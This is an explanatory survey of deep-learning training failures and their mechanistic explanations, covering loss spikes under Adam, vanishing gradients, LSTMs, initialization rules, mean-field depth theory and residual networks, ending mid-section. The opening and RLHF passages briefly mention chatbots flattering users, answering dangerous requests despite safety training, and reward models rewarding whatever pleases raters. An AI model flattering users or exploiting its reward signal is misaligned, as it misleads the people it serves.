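# Deep learning failures that prompted mechanistic explanations

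## What does it mean to explain a failure of a neural network?

A neural network is a computer program that gets its behaviour from training on examples. Its designers choose how it learns without specifying what it learns, and networks have failed in ways that nobody predicted. Early networks with many layers failed to train, large training runs diverged, and trained networks lost old skills when they learned new ones. Image classifiers mislabelled images after changes too small for a person to see. Chatbots malfunctioned when given odd words, answered dangerous requests despite their safety training, or flattered their users.

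Engineers can often stop a failure without knowing what caused it. *COPUS* (2026), a paper on the setup of large training runs, describes how Google rescued the training of PaLM, a language model with 540 billion adjustable numbers. The model's error repeatedly shot up, so the team went back to a saved copy and skipped some data. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) later gave a partial explanation in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*. They traced such jumps to the way a common training algorithm sets its step size, but in models thousands of times smaller than PaLM. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) still lists the cause of the jumps in large runs as an open problem.

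### How a network learns

A network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of adjustable numbers called weights, adds an offset, and passes the result through a nonlinear function, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. In symbols, $h_\ell = f(W_\ell h_{\ell-1} + b_\ell)$, where $W_\ell$ holds the weights of layer $\ell$, $b_\ell$ is the offset, $f$ is the nonlinear function and $h_\ell$ is the layer's output. The numbers in $h_\ell$ are the layer's activations. They depend on the input, while the weights are fixed once training ends.

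Training tries to lower the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The gradient of the loss gives the direction and rate at which it changes as the weights change, and gradient descent moves all the weights a small step the opposite way:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Backpropagation computes the gradient by starting from the loss and applying the chain rule back through the layers, so the gradient for an early layer is a product of many factors from the layers above it. In practice each step uses a small batch of examples, and most large models train with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients.

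### Transformers and how they become chatbots

The transformer is the type of neural network behind ChatGPT and Claude. It receives text as tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a vector (list of numbers) that represents the token. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output.

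A layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which copy information from some token positions to others. Each head turns the stream at every position into a query, a key and a value. The better the query at one position matches the key at another, the more of the second position's value the head copies into the first. The second part, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), is a small ordinary network that transforms each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of models, write the state after layer $\ell$ as a sum (leaving out some rescaling steps):

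$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( \mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k \right)$$

with $h_0$ the embedding. Because the components add up like this, a researcher can take out one term and see what happens to the rest. After the last layer the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities, from which the model draws the next token.

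Developers train a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and the loss is low when the model gives high probability to the token that comes next. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to instructions.

Then there is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People look at two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use those choices to train a second network, the reward model, which should score the preferred answer $y_w$ above the rejected answer $y_l$. A common loss for a prompt $x$ is

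$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ squeezes the difference into the range from 0 to 1. The chatbot now writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier model. The score is the reward signal. It stands in for human judgement, so whatever pleases the raters earns a high score, accurate or not.

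### Fixes, local mechanisms and theories

A fix is a change that stops a failure, whether or not anyone knows why it works. For example, *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on a 300-billion-parameter model called Ling, describes training software that skips an update when the loss jumps and mixes the data from that update back into later batches.

A local mechanism is a tested causal account of one failure in one class of models. For example, Bai and colleagues trace loss jumps to Adam's running average, which reacts slowly. After a long spell of small gradients, the divisor keeps shrinking even as the gradients start to grow again, so the steps become too long.

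A general theory predicts new cases or quantities across architectures, data and tasks. Researchers dispute whether deep learning has, or can have, such a theory, but small examples exist. Suppose the loss is a bowl, $L = \lambda\theta^2/2$, with curvature $\lambda$. Each step of plain gradient descent multiplies $\theta$ by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, so the weight swings further from zero at each step whenever $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$. This rule gives a stability limit for any network whose loss is locally bowl-shaped. It does not explain how the curvature got so high, and it does not carry over to Adam unchanged. Bai and colleagues show that Adam's loss can spike on this same bowl at learning rates far below the limit.

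### Two meanings of "mechanistic"

*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a final one. One of its examples is the synapse, where a nerve cell releases a chemical that drifts across a gap, binds to receptors on the next cell and changes that cell's voltage. Each step in the explanation names something that happens, and the explanation is incomplete wherever nobody can say what a step consists of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a looser definition that philosophers now widely use, in which a mechanism consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so as to be responsible for the phenomenon. This definition doesn't require regularity, so it allows for a mechanism that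 operates only once.

The philosopher James Woodward defines causation in terms of intervention. Roughly, one thing causes another if you could change the second by intervening on the first. A falling barometer predicts rain but does not cause it, since pushing the needle down by hand does not bring rain. Woodward also requires that each part of a mechanism can be changed without altering how the others work. Critics object that it is hard to say what makes a claim about a hypothetical intervention true. This objection is weaker for neural networks, because a researcher can change one number in the network and run it again. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) applies both ideas, organised parts and intervention, to language models.

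According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his analysis of network components from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output. The paper identifies four ways that researchers who study the insides of networks now use the term. The strictest use requires causal evidence about the steps between input and output, while a looser one covers any study of a model's internals. The other two refer to a research community and to interpretability as a whole.

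In this second sense, the parts are either components of a trained network, such as attention heads, or directions in its activation space along which some property of the model's state varies. The standard example is the induction head. A small transformer given the sequence A B C A B should continue with C. One head copies the identity of each token into the position after it, so the position holding C also contains information about B. A later head, at the second B, uses this information to attend to the position holding C and raises C's logit. Barez and colleagues report that removing such heads impairs this ability in attention-only models.

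*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that mechanistic interpretability seeks what philosophers call mechanistic explanation, which explains a phenomenon by its parts and their interactions. For chatbots, this mostly coincides with explaining what happens inside the trained network. The two differ for failures of training. When the loss jumps, the relevant parts include gradients and Adam's running averages, which interact over many steps and can't be found by inspecting only the finished network.

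### Reading activations and changing them

Decoding means predicting a property from a model's activations. A researcher freezes the model, collects activations from one layer and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property such as whether a word is a noun. If the probe does well, the activations contain that information. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that because the researcher trains the probe separately from the model, its score doesn't show whether the model uses the information for its own predictions. The score may not even reflect the intended property. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) notes that a probe for grammatical category can succeed by identifying individual words and memorising each one's category.

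The remaining techniques intervene on the model as it runs. Steering adds a vector to the activations, $h \to h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Ablation removes part of the model's activity, for example by setting a head's output to zero or by subtracting the activations' component along a unit vector $v$, $h \to h - (v \cdot h)v$. Patching replaces activations with ones saved from a run on a different input. If the output then moves towards the answer for that other input, the patched activations had some causal influence on it.

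In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) compared decoding and patching in a vision transformer, which takes in patches of an image instead of words. They had trained it to count black shapes on a grid. In the last layers, probes could read the total from the image patches containing shapes more than 90 percent of the time, yet swapping those activations between images did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probes did much worse, but patching one shape's activations from a two-shape picture into a one-shape picture changed the answer from one to two. The shape was present in both pictures, so its activations must have carried some information about the total. That information was imprecise, since patching from a three-shape picture also changed the answer from one to two, never to three.

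A language model shows a similar gap. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that reads truthfulness from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had told to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They broke the model's activations into thousands of simpler features and ranked these twice, by how strongly the probe weighted them and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only about 12 percent of the top features appeared on both lists. Ablating these shared features flipped between 13 and 27 percent of answers, depending on how many were removed. Ablating features that only the probe relied on flipped 6 percent, and ablating random ones flipped 1 percent. Almost all the flips were from "true" to "false", and they did not make the model more honest. This is one model on one task, but together with the counting experiment it shows that a good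 probe score cannot replace an intervention.

Interventions can also mislead. A direction that steers a model towards refusing requests may not be the only place where the model represents refusal, and a network may have several routes to the same output, so cutting one changes little. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit (a set of connected components) typically explains 60 to 80 percent of a behaviour's variation.

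### Four tests for an explanation

One way to test an explanation, which applies Woodward's idea to engineering, is to change the proposed cause and see whether the failure disappears. Its disappearance isn't enough to confirm the explanation, because a crude enough change will remove almost any failure. Meta's team dealt with instabilities in its OPT model by restarting with a lower learning rate. Smaller steps can stabilize a run whatever is wrong with it, so the success doesn't identify a particular cause. A good test changes little besides the suspected cause and compares the result with that of an equally large change somewhere irrelevant, as Tiwari and colleagues did with their random features.

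An explanation should also predict cases or numbers that nobody used to build it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) includes falsifiability in its definition of the field. The easiest test is to hold back some data. When Tiwari and colleagues chose their features on one half of the statements and measured the effect on the other half, the shared features still had a larger effect than the probe-only ones, flipping 12 percent of answers compared with 8.5 percent, but the gap was smaller than before. A harder test is to predict the learning rate at which a new network will diverge.

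An explanation found in one architecture may not hold in others. In a two-layer transformer without MLPs, the two heads are enough to complete the pattern A B C A B. According to Barez and colleagues, the same principle holds in larger models, but the mechanism is more complicated. Two architectures can also fail in the same visible way for different reasons, so a shared symptom doesn't show that an explanation for one applies to the other.

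The last test is whether the explanation changed how people built later systems. This measures usefulness more than truth, and the explanation must have come before the change. Bai and colleagues recommend lowering $\beta_2$, the setting that controls how slowly Adam's running average reacts, which made loss jumps rarer in their experiments. They find it encouraging that many recent large-model projects already use 0.95 or less instead of the default 0.999. But some of the projects they cite date from 2023 and 2024, before their paper appeared, so their explanation could not have prompted those choices.

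## Why did early deep networks fail to learn?

In the 1990s and 2000s, researchers struggled to train networks with more than a few layers. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by each layer's derivatives as it works back from the output. In many networks, this repeated multiplication shrank the gradient almost to nothing before it reached the early layers, so they barely changed while the layers nearest the output learned. This is called the vanishing gradient problem. The same multiplication can also make the gradient explode, growing from layer to layer until a single update moves the weights far from any useful value.

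### The product behind the vanishing gradient

Let $z_\ell = W_\ell h_{\ell-1} + b_\ell$ be the numbers that enter the nonlinear function $f$ in layer $\ell$. The Jacobian of the layer is the table of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. By the chain rule it equals $J_\ell = D_\ell W_\ell$, where $D_\ell$ is a diagonal table of the slopes $f'(z_\ell)$. In a network with $d$ layers, the gradient at layer $k$ is therefore

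$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_k} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_d} \, J_d \, J_{d-1} \cdots J_{k+1}$$

If every layer has one neuron, each Jacobian is a single number, the activation function's slope times the weight. Early networks mostly used the logistic sigmoid, $f(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, whose slope, $f(1-f)$, peaks at 0.25 when $z = 0$. With weights of 1, twenty layers multiply the gradient by at most $0.25^{20}$, or about $9 \times 10^{-13}$. A weight needs a magnitude of at least 4 to offset even the largest possible slope.

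In *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen*, a diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, Hochreiter (1991) analysed this product in recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and feeds its activations back into itself. Unrolled over time, it is a deep network with one layer per time step and the same weights in every layer. The gradient has to pass back through 99 layers to connect an output at step 100 with an input at step 1. Hochreiter gives the example of a network that steers a vehicle through a maze and receives an error only when it reaches a dead end, long after the wrong turn.

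In Hochreiter's experiments, the activations mostly stayed between 0.2 and 0.8, which gives an average slope of 0.22, and the weights started with an average size of 0.1. Each step back along a single path multiplied the error by about 0.022, and nine steps multiplied it by about $10^{-15}$. A network contains many such paths, but their contributions partly cancel because some are positive and others negative. Hochreiter also saw the opposite failure when he held some of the weights fixed. Other weights then often grew until the computer's numbers overflowed, and a smaller learning rate only delayed this. He concluded that the product of slopes and weights along a path falls or rises exponentially, so keeping it near 1 is slow and difficult. Starting with weights near zero, as was usual, makes the product tiny from the start.

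A later article, Hochreiter, in *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions*, puts a ceiling on the sum over all paths. With $N$ sigmoid neurons and no weight larger than $w_{\max}$, an error that travels back $q$ steps keeps at most a fraction

$$N \left( \frac{N w_{\max}}{4} \right)^q$$

of its size. For ten neurons with weights up to 0.2, that is about $10^{-5}$ after 20 steps.

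Neither larger weights nor a higher learning rate solves the vanishing gradient problem. Larger weights push the neurons' inputs far from zero, where the sigmoid is nearly flat, and its slope falls faster than the weight grows. A higher learning rate enlarges every update by the same factor, so recent inputs still influence the updates far more than distant ones do.

### Why a robust memory loses its gradient

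The calculation so far leaves a way out, since a network might learn weights that keep the product near 1. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, argued that a network with a reliable memory cannot take it. They asked for a system that stores information for any length of time, resists noise in its later inputs, and learns in reasonable time. Their test case was a single recurrent neuron:

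$$a_t = w \tanh(a_{t-1}) + h_t$$

Here $h_t$ is the input at time $t$, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1 with a slope of 1 at zero. If $w$ exceeds 1, the neuron has two resting states, one positive and one negative. It can then store one bit as the sign of its activation, and small inputs can't flip that sign however long they last.

The experiment gave the neuron three inputs that gradient descent could adjust, followed by 17 steps of random noise. Training had to tune those inputs so that the neuron ended near 0.8 for one class and near −0.8 for the other. It rarely succeeded when the noise was strong or $w$ started small. Bengio and colleagues then fixed the noise level, started $w$ at 1.25 and lengthened the sequence. The neuron was able to hold the bit, but as the sequence grew longer, gradient descent extremely rarely found the inputs that would set it.

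For $w = 1.25$, the resting states lie at about ±0.89, where one step multiplies a small disturbance by $1.25\,(1 - \tanh^2 0.89)$, or about 0.62, so noise dies away. The gradient with respect to an old state shrinks by the same factor at each step, because it measures how much a small change in that state would alter the present one. After 20 steps, about $7 \times 10^{-5}$ of the gradient remains.

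Bengio and colleagues proved the general version for networks that store information in hyperbolic attractors. These are states, or sets of states, at which every eigenvalue of the network's Jacobian is smaller than 1 in size, so the network returns to them after a small disturbance. If the network stays in the region where disturbances shrink, it keeps the stored information, but its gradients vanish exponentially. Outside that region, small disturbances grow and can move the network into the wrong state.

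The 1994 theorem applies only to networks that store information using hyperbolic attractors. Johnston, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the problem of learning long-term dependencies in recurrent neural networks*, trained more than 40,000 recurrent networks under systematically varied settings. Their results contradict the common belief that networks learn long-term dependencies poorly whenever gradients vanish or explode during training. The networks could learn dynamics that do not correspond to hyperbolic attractors, and the learning rate strongly affected whether they succeeded. The theorem still holds, but it explains less well why any particular recurrent network failed.

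### The LSTM's additive memory

Hochreiter's thesis already contained the core of a remedy. For a neuron that feeds back into itself with weight $w$, the error stays constant only if $w f'(z) = 1$ for every $z$. Only a straight line has the same slope everywhere, so the neuron must be linear, and the simplest choice is a linear neuron with a self-weight of 1. Hochreiter also encountered a conflict that Bengio and colleagues later generalized. A sigmoid neuron's resting values attract nearby values only if $w f'(z)$ is below 1, but the error stays constant only if it equals 1.

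A linear neuron keeps whatever enters it, including noise. Long short-term memory (LSTM), which Hochreiter and his supervisor Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, protects it with gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step. In a simplified form, the memory cell $c$ follows

$$c_t = c_{t-1} + i_t \, g_t$$

where $g_t$ is the proposed new content and $i_t$ is the input gate. Along the direct path from $c_{t-1}$ to $c_t$ the derivative is 1, so any number of steps leaves the gradient unchanged. The cell resists noise because the gate can close, and it doesn't need old disturbances to fade. (The gates themselves depend on earlier outputs, which creates other paths back through time. The original training method cut off the error along those.) Later versions add a forget gate that multiplies the old content by a number between 0 and 1. If that number stays at 0.99,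 37 percent of the gradient is left after 100 steps.

Hochreiter compared the LSTM with older methods on sequences that differed only in their first symbol, which the network had to reproduce at the end. One of these methods, real-time recurrent learning, succeeded in at most 78 percent of trials when the gap was four steps and in none when it was ten. Raising its learning rate tenfold at the four-step gap cut the success rate to 22 percent, although the successful runs finished sooner. With a gap of 100 steps, standard backpropagation through time never succeeded, while the LSTM always did, after about 5,000 training sequences. On a harder task with random symbols in the gap, the LSTM learned to handle 1,000 steps after 49,000 sequences, compared with 30,000 for 50 steps.

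The vanishing-gradient explanation predicts this result, but the result isn't a clean test of the explanation, because the LSTM adds gates as well as a constant path for the gradient.

*On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2013) treats vanishing and exploding gradients as separate obstacles to training. Exploding gradients have a simple fix called clipping, which scales the gradient down whenever its length exceeds a set limit. Clipping does not help with vanishing gradients, because scaling the gradient up would not restore the balance between near and distant inputs.

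### Choosing the starting weights

Image classification networks have no time steps, but their gradients contain the same kind of product, with different weights in each layer. Designers draw those weights at random before training, so they can choose how large the product is at the start.

Suppose a neuron adds up $N_{\text{in}}$ inputs, each multiplied by an independent random weight with mean zero and variance $v$. The variance of the sum is

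$$\mathrm{Var}(z) = N_{\text{in}} \, v \, \mathbb{E}[h^2]$$

where $\mathbb{E}[h^2]$ is the average squared input. For small inputs tanh is almost the identity, so each layer multiplies the variance of the signal by $N_{\text{in}} v$, and the signal keeps its size if $v = 1/N_{\text{in}}$. On the way back, each neuron collects gradients from the $N_{\text{out}}$ neurons it feeds. By the same argument the gradient keeps its size if $v = 1/N_{\text{out}}$.

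When a layer has different numbers of inputs and outputs, no single value satisfies both conditions. Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio proposed a compromise in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (2010):

$$v = \frac{2}{N_{\text{in}} + N_{\text{out}}}$$

For a layer with 400 inputs and 100 outputs, $v$ is 0.004. The layer then multiplies the signal's variance by 1.6 and the gradient's variance by 0.4, which is tolerable for one layer but bad for twenty in a row.

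Glorot and Bengio's rule assumes an activation function that is nearly linear around zero. By 2015 many networks used the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Half of a symmetric random signal is negative, so a ReLU halves its average square. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) derived an initialization that compensates by doubling the variance of the weights, to $v = 2/N_{\text{in}}$. Under Glorot and Bengio's rule, the signal in a ReLU network of constant width loses half its variance at every layer, so over 30 layers the variance shrinks by a factor of about a billion.

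Kaiming He and colleagues report that their initialization rule let them train extremely deep ReLU networks from scratch. They also report the first result better than human performance on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test. Those networks also used a new activation function, so it is unclear from the score how much the initialization contributed.

Both rules give one good value for the weight variance, but not the depth at which a network with a different value can no longer be trained.

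### Order, chaos and trainable depth

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, supplied the mathematics for that question. They borrowed mean-field theory from physics, where it replaces the combined effect of many random parts with their average. Every layer has $N$ neurons, the weights are Gaussian with variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, and the offsets are Gaussian with variance $\sigma_b^2$. Each $z$ is then a sum of many independent terms, so in a wide layer it is close to Gaussian and its variance $q$ describes it completely. From one layer to the next,

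$$q_\ell = \sigma_w^2 \, \mathbb{E}\!\left[ f\!\left(\sqrt{q_{\ell-1}}\, Z\right)^2 \right] + \sigma_b^2$$

where $Z$ is a standard Gaussian variable. Although the weights are random, this recursion is not. In tanh networks $q$ settles at a fixed value $q^*$, often within four layers.

Two inputs $a$ and $b$ need a second recursion, for the covariance between their signals:

$$q^{ab}_\ell = \sigma_w^2 \, \mathbb{E}\big[ f(u_a) f(u_b) \big] + \sigma_b^2$$

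Here $u_a$ and $u_b$ are Gaussian variables with the variances and covariance of the layer before. Dividing the covariance by $q^*$ gives the correlation $c$. If two inputs are identical, $c$ is 1 and stays 1. Whether nearly identical inputs stay together depends on

$$\chi = \sigma_w^2 \, \mathbb{E}\!\left[ f'\!\left(\sqrt{q^*}\, Z\right)^2 \right]$$

When a small disturbance $u$ is added to a layer's input, the random weights turn it into $N$ numbers, each with variance $\sigma_w^2 |u|^2 / N$. The nonlinear function $f$ then multiplies each number by its slope $f'$. The result has an average squared length of $\sigma_w^2 \, \mathbb{E}[f'^2] \, |u|^2$, so $\chi = \sigma_w^2 \, \mathbb{E}[f'^2]$ is the average factor by which one layer multiplies the squared length of a disturbance.

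When $\chi$ is below 1, the network is in what Poole and colleagues call the ordered phase. Disturbances shrink and any two inputs end up with the same activations, so photographs of a cat and a truck become indistinguishable by the top layer. When $\chi$ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase, where nearby inputs drift apart until two almost identical photographs of the same cat have quite different activations. The correlation typically takes about 20 layers to settle. Simulated tanh networks with 1,000 neurons per layer closely followed both recursions.

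Poole and colleagues were studying which functions deep networks can compute, and there chaos is an advantage: the curvature of the functions grows exponentially with depth. For training it is a hazard. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, worked out what happens to the gradient on its way back. If all layers have the same width, its mean square $g$ follows

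$$g_\ell = \chi \, g_{\ell+1}$$

With $\chi = 0.9$, 100 layers multiply the mean squared gradient by $0.9^{100}$, or about $2.7 \times 10^{-5}$. With $\chi = 1.1$, the factor is about $1.4 \times 10^4$. The gradient's typical size changes by the square root of these factors, so it shrinks to about 0.005 of its original value in the first network and grows about 117-fold in the second. Gradients vanish in the ordered phase ($\chi < 1$) and explode in the chaotic phase ($\chi > 1$). They keep their size at any depth only at $\chi = 1$, which physicists would call a critical point.

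The two earlier rules follow from this condition. A ReLU's slope is 1 for half of its inputs and 0 for the rest, so $\mathbb{E}[f'^2] = 1/2$ and $\chi = \sigma_w^2/2$. Setting $\chi$ to 1 gives $\sigma_w^2 = 2$, a weight variance of $2/N$, which is He's rule. With tanh and no offsets, the critical point is at $\sigma_w^2 = 1$, where the activations are so small that every slope is close to 1. This is Glorot and Bengio's rule for layers of equal width. For the logistic sigmoid, $f'^2$ never exceeds 1/16, so at $\sigma_w^2 = 1$ each layer shrinks the mean squared gradient by a factor of at least 16.

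Schoenholz and colleagues exclude ReLU from their framework because its activations have no upper limit, and $q$ may keep growing without settling at any $q^*$. $\chi$ can still be calculated because a ReLU's slope depends only on the sign of its input.

Away from the critical point, the correlation between two inputs approaches its final value as $e^{-\ell/\xi_c}$, where $\xi_c$ is a number of layers called the depth scale. In the ordered phase

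$$\xi_c = -\frac{1}{\ln \chi}$$

so $\xi_c$ is about 9.5 layers at $\chi = 0.9$ and about 100 layers at $\chi = 0.99$, and it grows without limit as $\chi$ approaches 1. The chaotic phase has a similar formula, which also gives a finite depth. Schoenholz and colleagues proposed that a network can train only if its depth is not much larger than $\xi_c$. Beyond that, the top layers no longer contain information about how the inputs were related.

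### Predicted and observed depth

They first checked the gradients in random tanh networks with 240 layers of 300 neurons each. The gradients shrank or grew exponentially over many orders of magnitude, at close to the predicted rate. The measurements differed from the theory near the critical point, and they attribute this mainly to the layers' finite width.

They then trained networks with 10 to 300 layers and $\sigma_w^2$ between 1 and 4 on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Networks trained successfully up to a depth of about $6\xi_c$, which would be 57 layers at $\chi = 0.9$. The factor of six came from short runs on MNIST, and the same boundary also fitted longer runs, runs on CIFAR-10 and runs with a different training algorithm.

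Nobody had derived the factor of six in the maximum trainable depth of about $6\xi_c$, and Schoenholz and colleagues say it would be interesting to understand. At that depth, the difference between the correlation and its final value has shrunk about 400-fold. *Deep Learning Theory Review* (2019) shows the same kind of boundary at about $4.5\xi_c$. The theory thus predicts how the trainable depth varies with the starting weights, up to a constant that must be measured.

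Dropout, a training method that switches off a random selection of neurons at each step, provided a sharper test of the theory. With dropout, even two copies of the same input gradually become less alike as they pass through the layers. According to the theory, any amount of dropout removes the critical point and limits how deep a network can be and still train. When Schoenholz and colleagues dropped just 1 percent of the neurons, networks deeper than about 100 layers no longer trained.

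The dropout experiment also shows that a deep network can fail to train without a vanishing gradient, because its activations and gradients no longer reflect which inputs are alike. Near the old critical point, gradients keep a stable size even with dropout, but the correlations between inputs, and between their gradients, still decay. If only gradient size mattered, very deep networks would still have trained there, but they did not. $\xi_c$ predicted the boundary at all three dropout rates.

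### From average stretch to dynamical isometry

$\chi$ is an average, so it doesn't show how much the stretch varies between directions. A network's overall Jacobian, from input to output, could stretch one direction tenfold and flatten 99 others to zero, losing almost all the information about the input, and its mean squared stretch would still be exactly 1.

Dynamical isometry is a stricter condition that requires all the singular values of a network's Jacobian to be close to 1. These values are the factors by which the Jacobian stretches its principal directions. Gaussian weights don't meet this condition in a deep network, because their singular values are spread out and multiplying many layers spreads them further. Orthogonal weight matrices rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, so their singular values are exactly 1. Combined with tanh neurons that stay in the nearly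 linear range, they bring the whole network close to isometry. Jeffrey Pennington and colleagues developed the idea for S-shaped activation functions in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (2017).

ReLU networks can't satisfy the condition. With orthogonal weights scaled to follow He's rule, each layer multiplies about half of the directions by zero and the other half by $\sqrt{2}$. The mean square of these factors is 1, as the rule intends, but none of these directions keeps its length.

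Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, extended the theory to convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across an image. Schoenholz and colleagues had said that their analysis would need extending to cover these. Other networks with hundreds or thousands of layers relied on residual connections (shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it) and batch normalization (rescaling activations during training), but it had been unclear whether such depths required them. Xiao and colleagues worked out the conditions for isometry, wrote an algorithm that generates random orthogonal filters, and trained plain convolutional networks with 10,000 layers or more, showing that the right starting weights are enough to train networks this deep.

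This is strong evidence for the signal-propagation account, since starting weights derived from the theory allowed training at a depth where plain networks had been impractical. The account comes close to a general theory, but only of whether a network can begin to train. It makes quantitative predictions and covers several activation functions, two architectures and more than one dataset.

The theory applies only at the start of training. Its recursions describe very wide networks with independent random weights, but from the first update onward the weights depend on the data and on each other. The gradient formula also treats the weights in the backward pass as independent of those in the forward pass, although they are the same weights. This approximation happened to match the measurements. The theory also doesn't give the learning rate, which Schoenholz and colleagues had to find by trying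 values between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-2}$.

A network that trains successfully may still classify new images poorly. The fully connected networks in *Deep Information Propagation* learned to label every training image correctly, but they were right on 55 percent of new CIFAR-10 photographs.

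## Why did batch normalization and residual connections make deep networks trainable?

By 2015, carefully chosen starting weights and batch normalization allowed image classifiers with tens of layers to start learning, but adding still more layers made them worse. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) called this the degradation problem in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, their 56-layer network made more errors than their 20-layer one, on both the training images and new ones. This rules out overfitting, since an overfitted network does well on the images it trained on.

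This is strange because a deeper network can compute anything that a shallower one can. Copying the 20 trained layers and setting the other 36 to the identity function, which passes its input through unchanged, would give the same error as the 20-layer network. So a solution that good existed, but gradient descent didn't find it.

On ImageNet, a plain 34-layer network learned reasonably well but had a higher error rate than an 18-layer one, 28.54 percent against 27.94 percent. Training for three times as many steps did not fix the problem. Kaiming He and colleagues thought vanishing gradients, the obvious suspect, were an unlikely cause, because their networks used batch normalization, which keeps the signal from dying out, and the gradients they measured had healthy sizes. They guessed that deep plain networks learn exponentially slowly, and left the reason to later work.

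### The residual block

Their remedy was to add each block's input to its output:

$$y = x + F(x)$$

Here $F$ is a stack of two or three ordinary layers, called the residual branch, and the path that carries $x$ around it is the skip connection. If a block should leave $x$ unchanged, training only has to push the weights in $F$ towards zero, which should be easier than learning the identity function through several nonlinear layers. The block's Jacobian is $I + J_F$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $J_F$ is the Jacobian of the branch. The identity term gives the gradient a direct route back through every block, much like the one through an LSTM's memory cell.

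Skip connections, which added no weights, reduced the 34-layer network's error on ImageNet to 25.03 percent, below the 27.88 percent of an 18-layer residual network. On CIFAR-10, a network with 1,202 layers reached a training error below 0.1 percent, but it did worse on new images than one with 110 layers. Kaiming He and colleagues attributed the worse result to overfitting.

Their hypothesis also implied that trained branches should make small changes. They found that layers in residual networks generally had smaller outputs than layers in plain networks, and that deeper residual networks had even smaller ones. This fits the hypothesis, which was a plausible motive for adding skip connections, but it doesn't explain why plain networks fail.

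### Gradients that resemble noise

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, proposed that deep networks are hard to train because similar inputs produce unrelated gradients, a problem that measuring gradient sizes does not reveal. They built random ReLU networks with a single number as input and 200 neurons per layer, then computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. Neighbouring inputs had similar gradients in a shallow network, but in a 24-layer network the gradients looked like white noise. Since each training step averages gradients over a batch of examples, unrelated gradients mostly cancel, however large each one is.

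The rate at which gradients decorrelate with depth follows from counting active neurons. Suppose each input activates half of the $N$ neurons in a layer, and a quarter of the $N$ neurons are active for both of two inputs. He initialization, which sets the weight variance to $2/N$, keeps the variance of the gradient constant across layers, but each layer multiplies the covariance between the two inputs' gradients by $N \times \tfrac14 \times 2/N = \tfrac12$. The correlation after $L$ layers is therefore $1/2^L$, which is about $10^{-15}$ for 50 layers.

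Without batch normalization, many neurons in deep layers are active for every input or for none, so they contribute little to the network's computation. Batch normalization makes most neurons active for about half the inputs, and it makes the activation pattern for one input a poor predictor of the pattern for a neighbouring input.

Skip connections alone don't solve the problem. Balduzzi and colleagues calculated that without normalization, the correlation still decays as $(3/4)^L$ and the gradient's variance grows as $2^L$. If the branches use batch normalization and each is multiplied by a constant $\alpha$, the correlation decays only as about $1/(\alpha\sqrt{L})$. For 100 layers, they predict a correlation of 0.1 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.7 at $\alpha = 0.1$.

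They then tested whether a network without skip connections would train if its gradients did not start out shattered. They gave it pairs of ReLUs with mirrored weights, which cancel the nonlinearity at the start:

$$W\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - W\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = Wx$$

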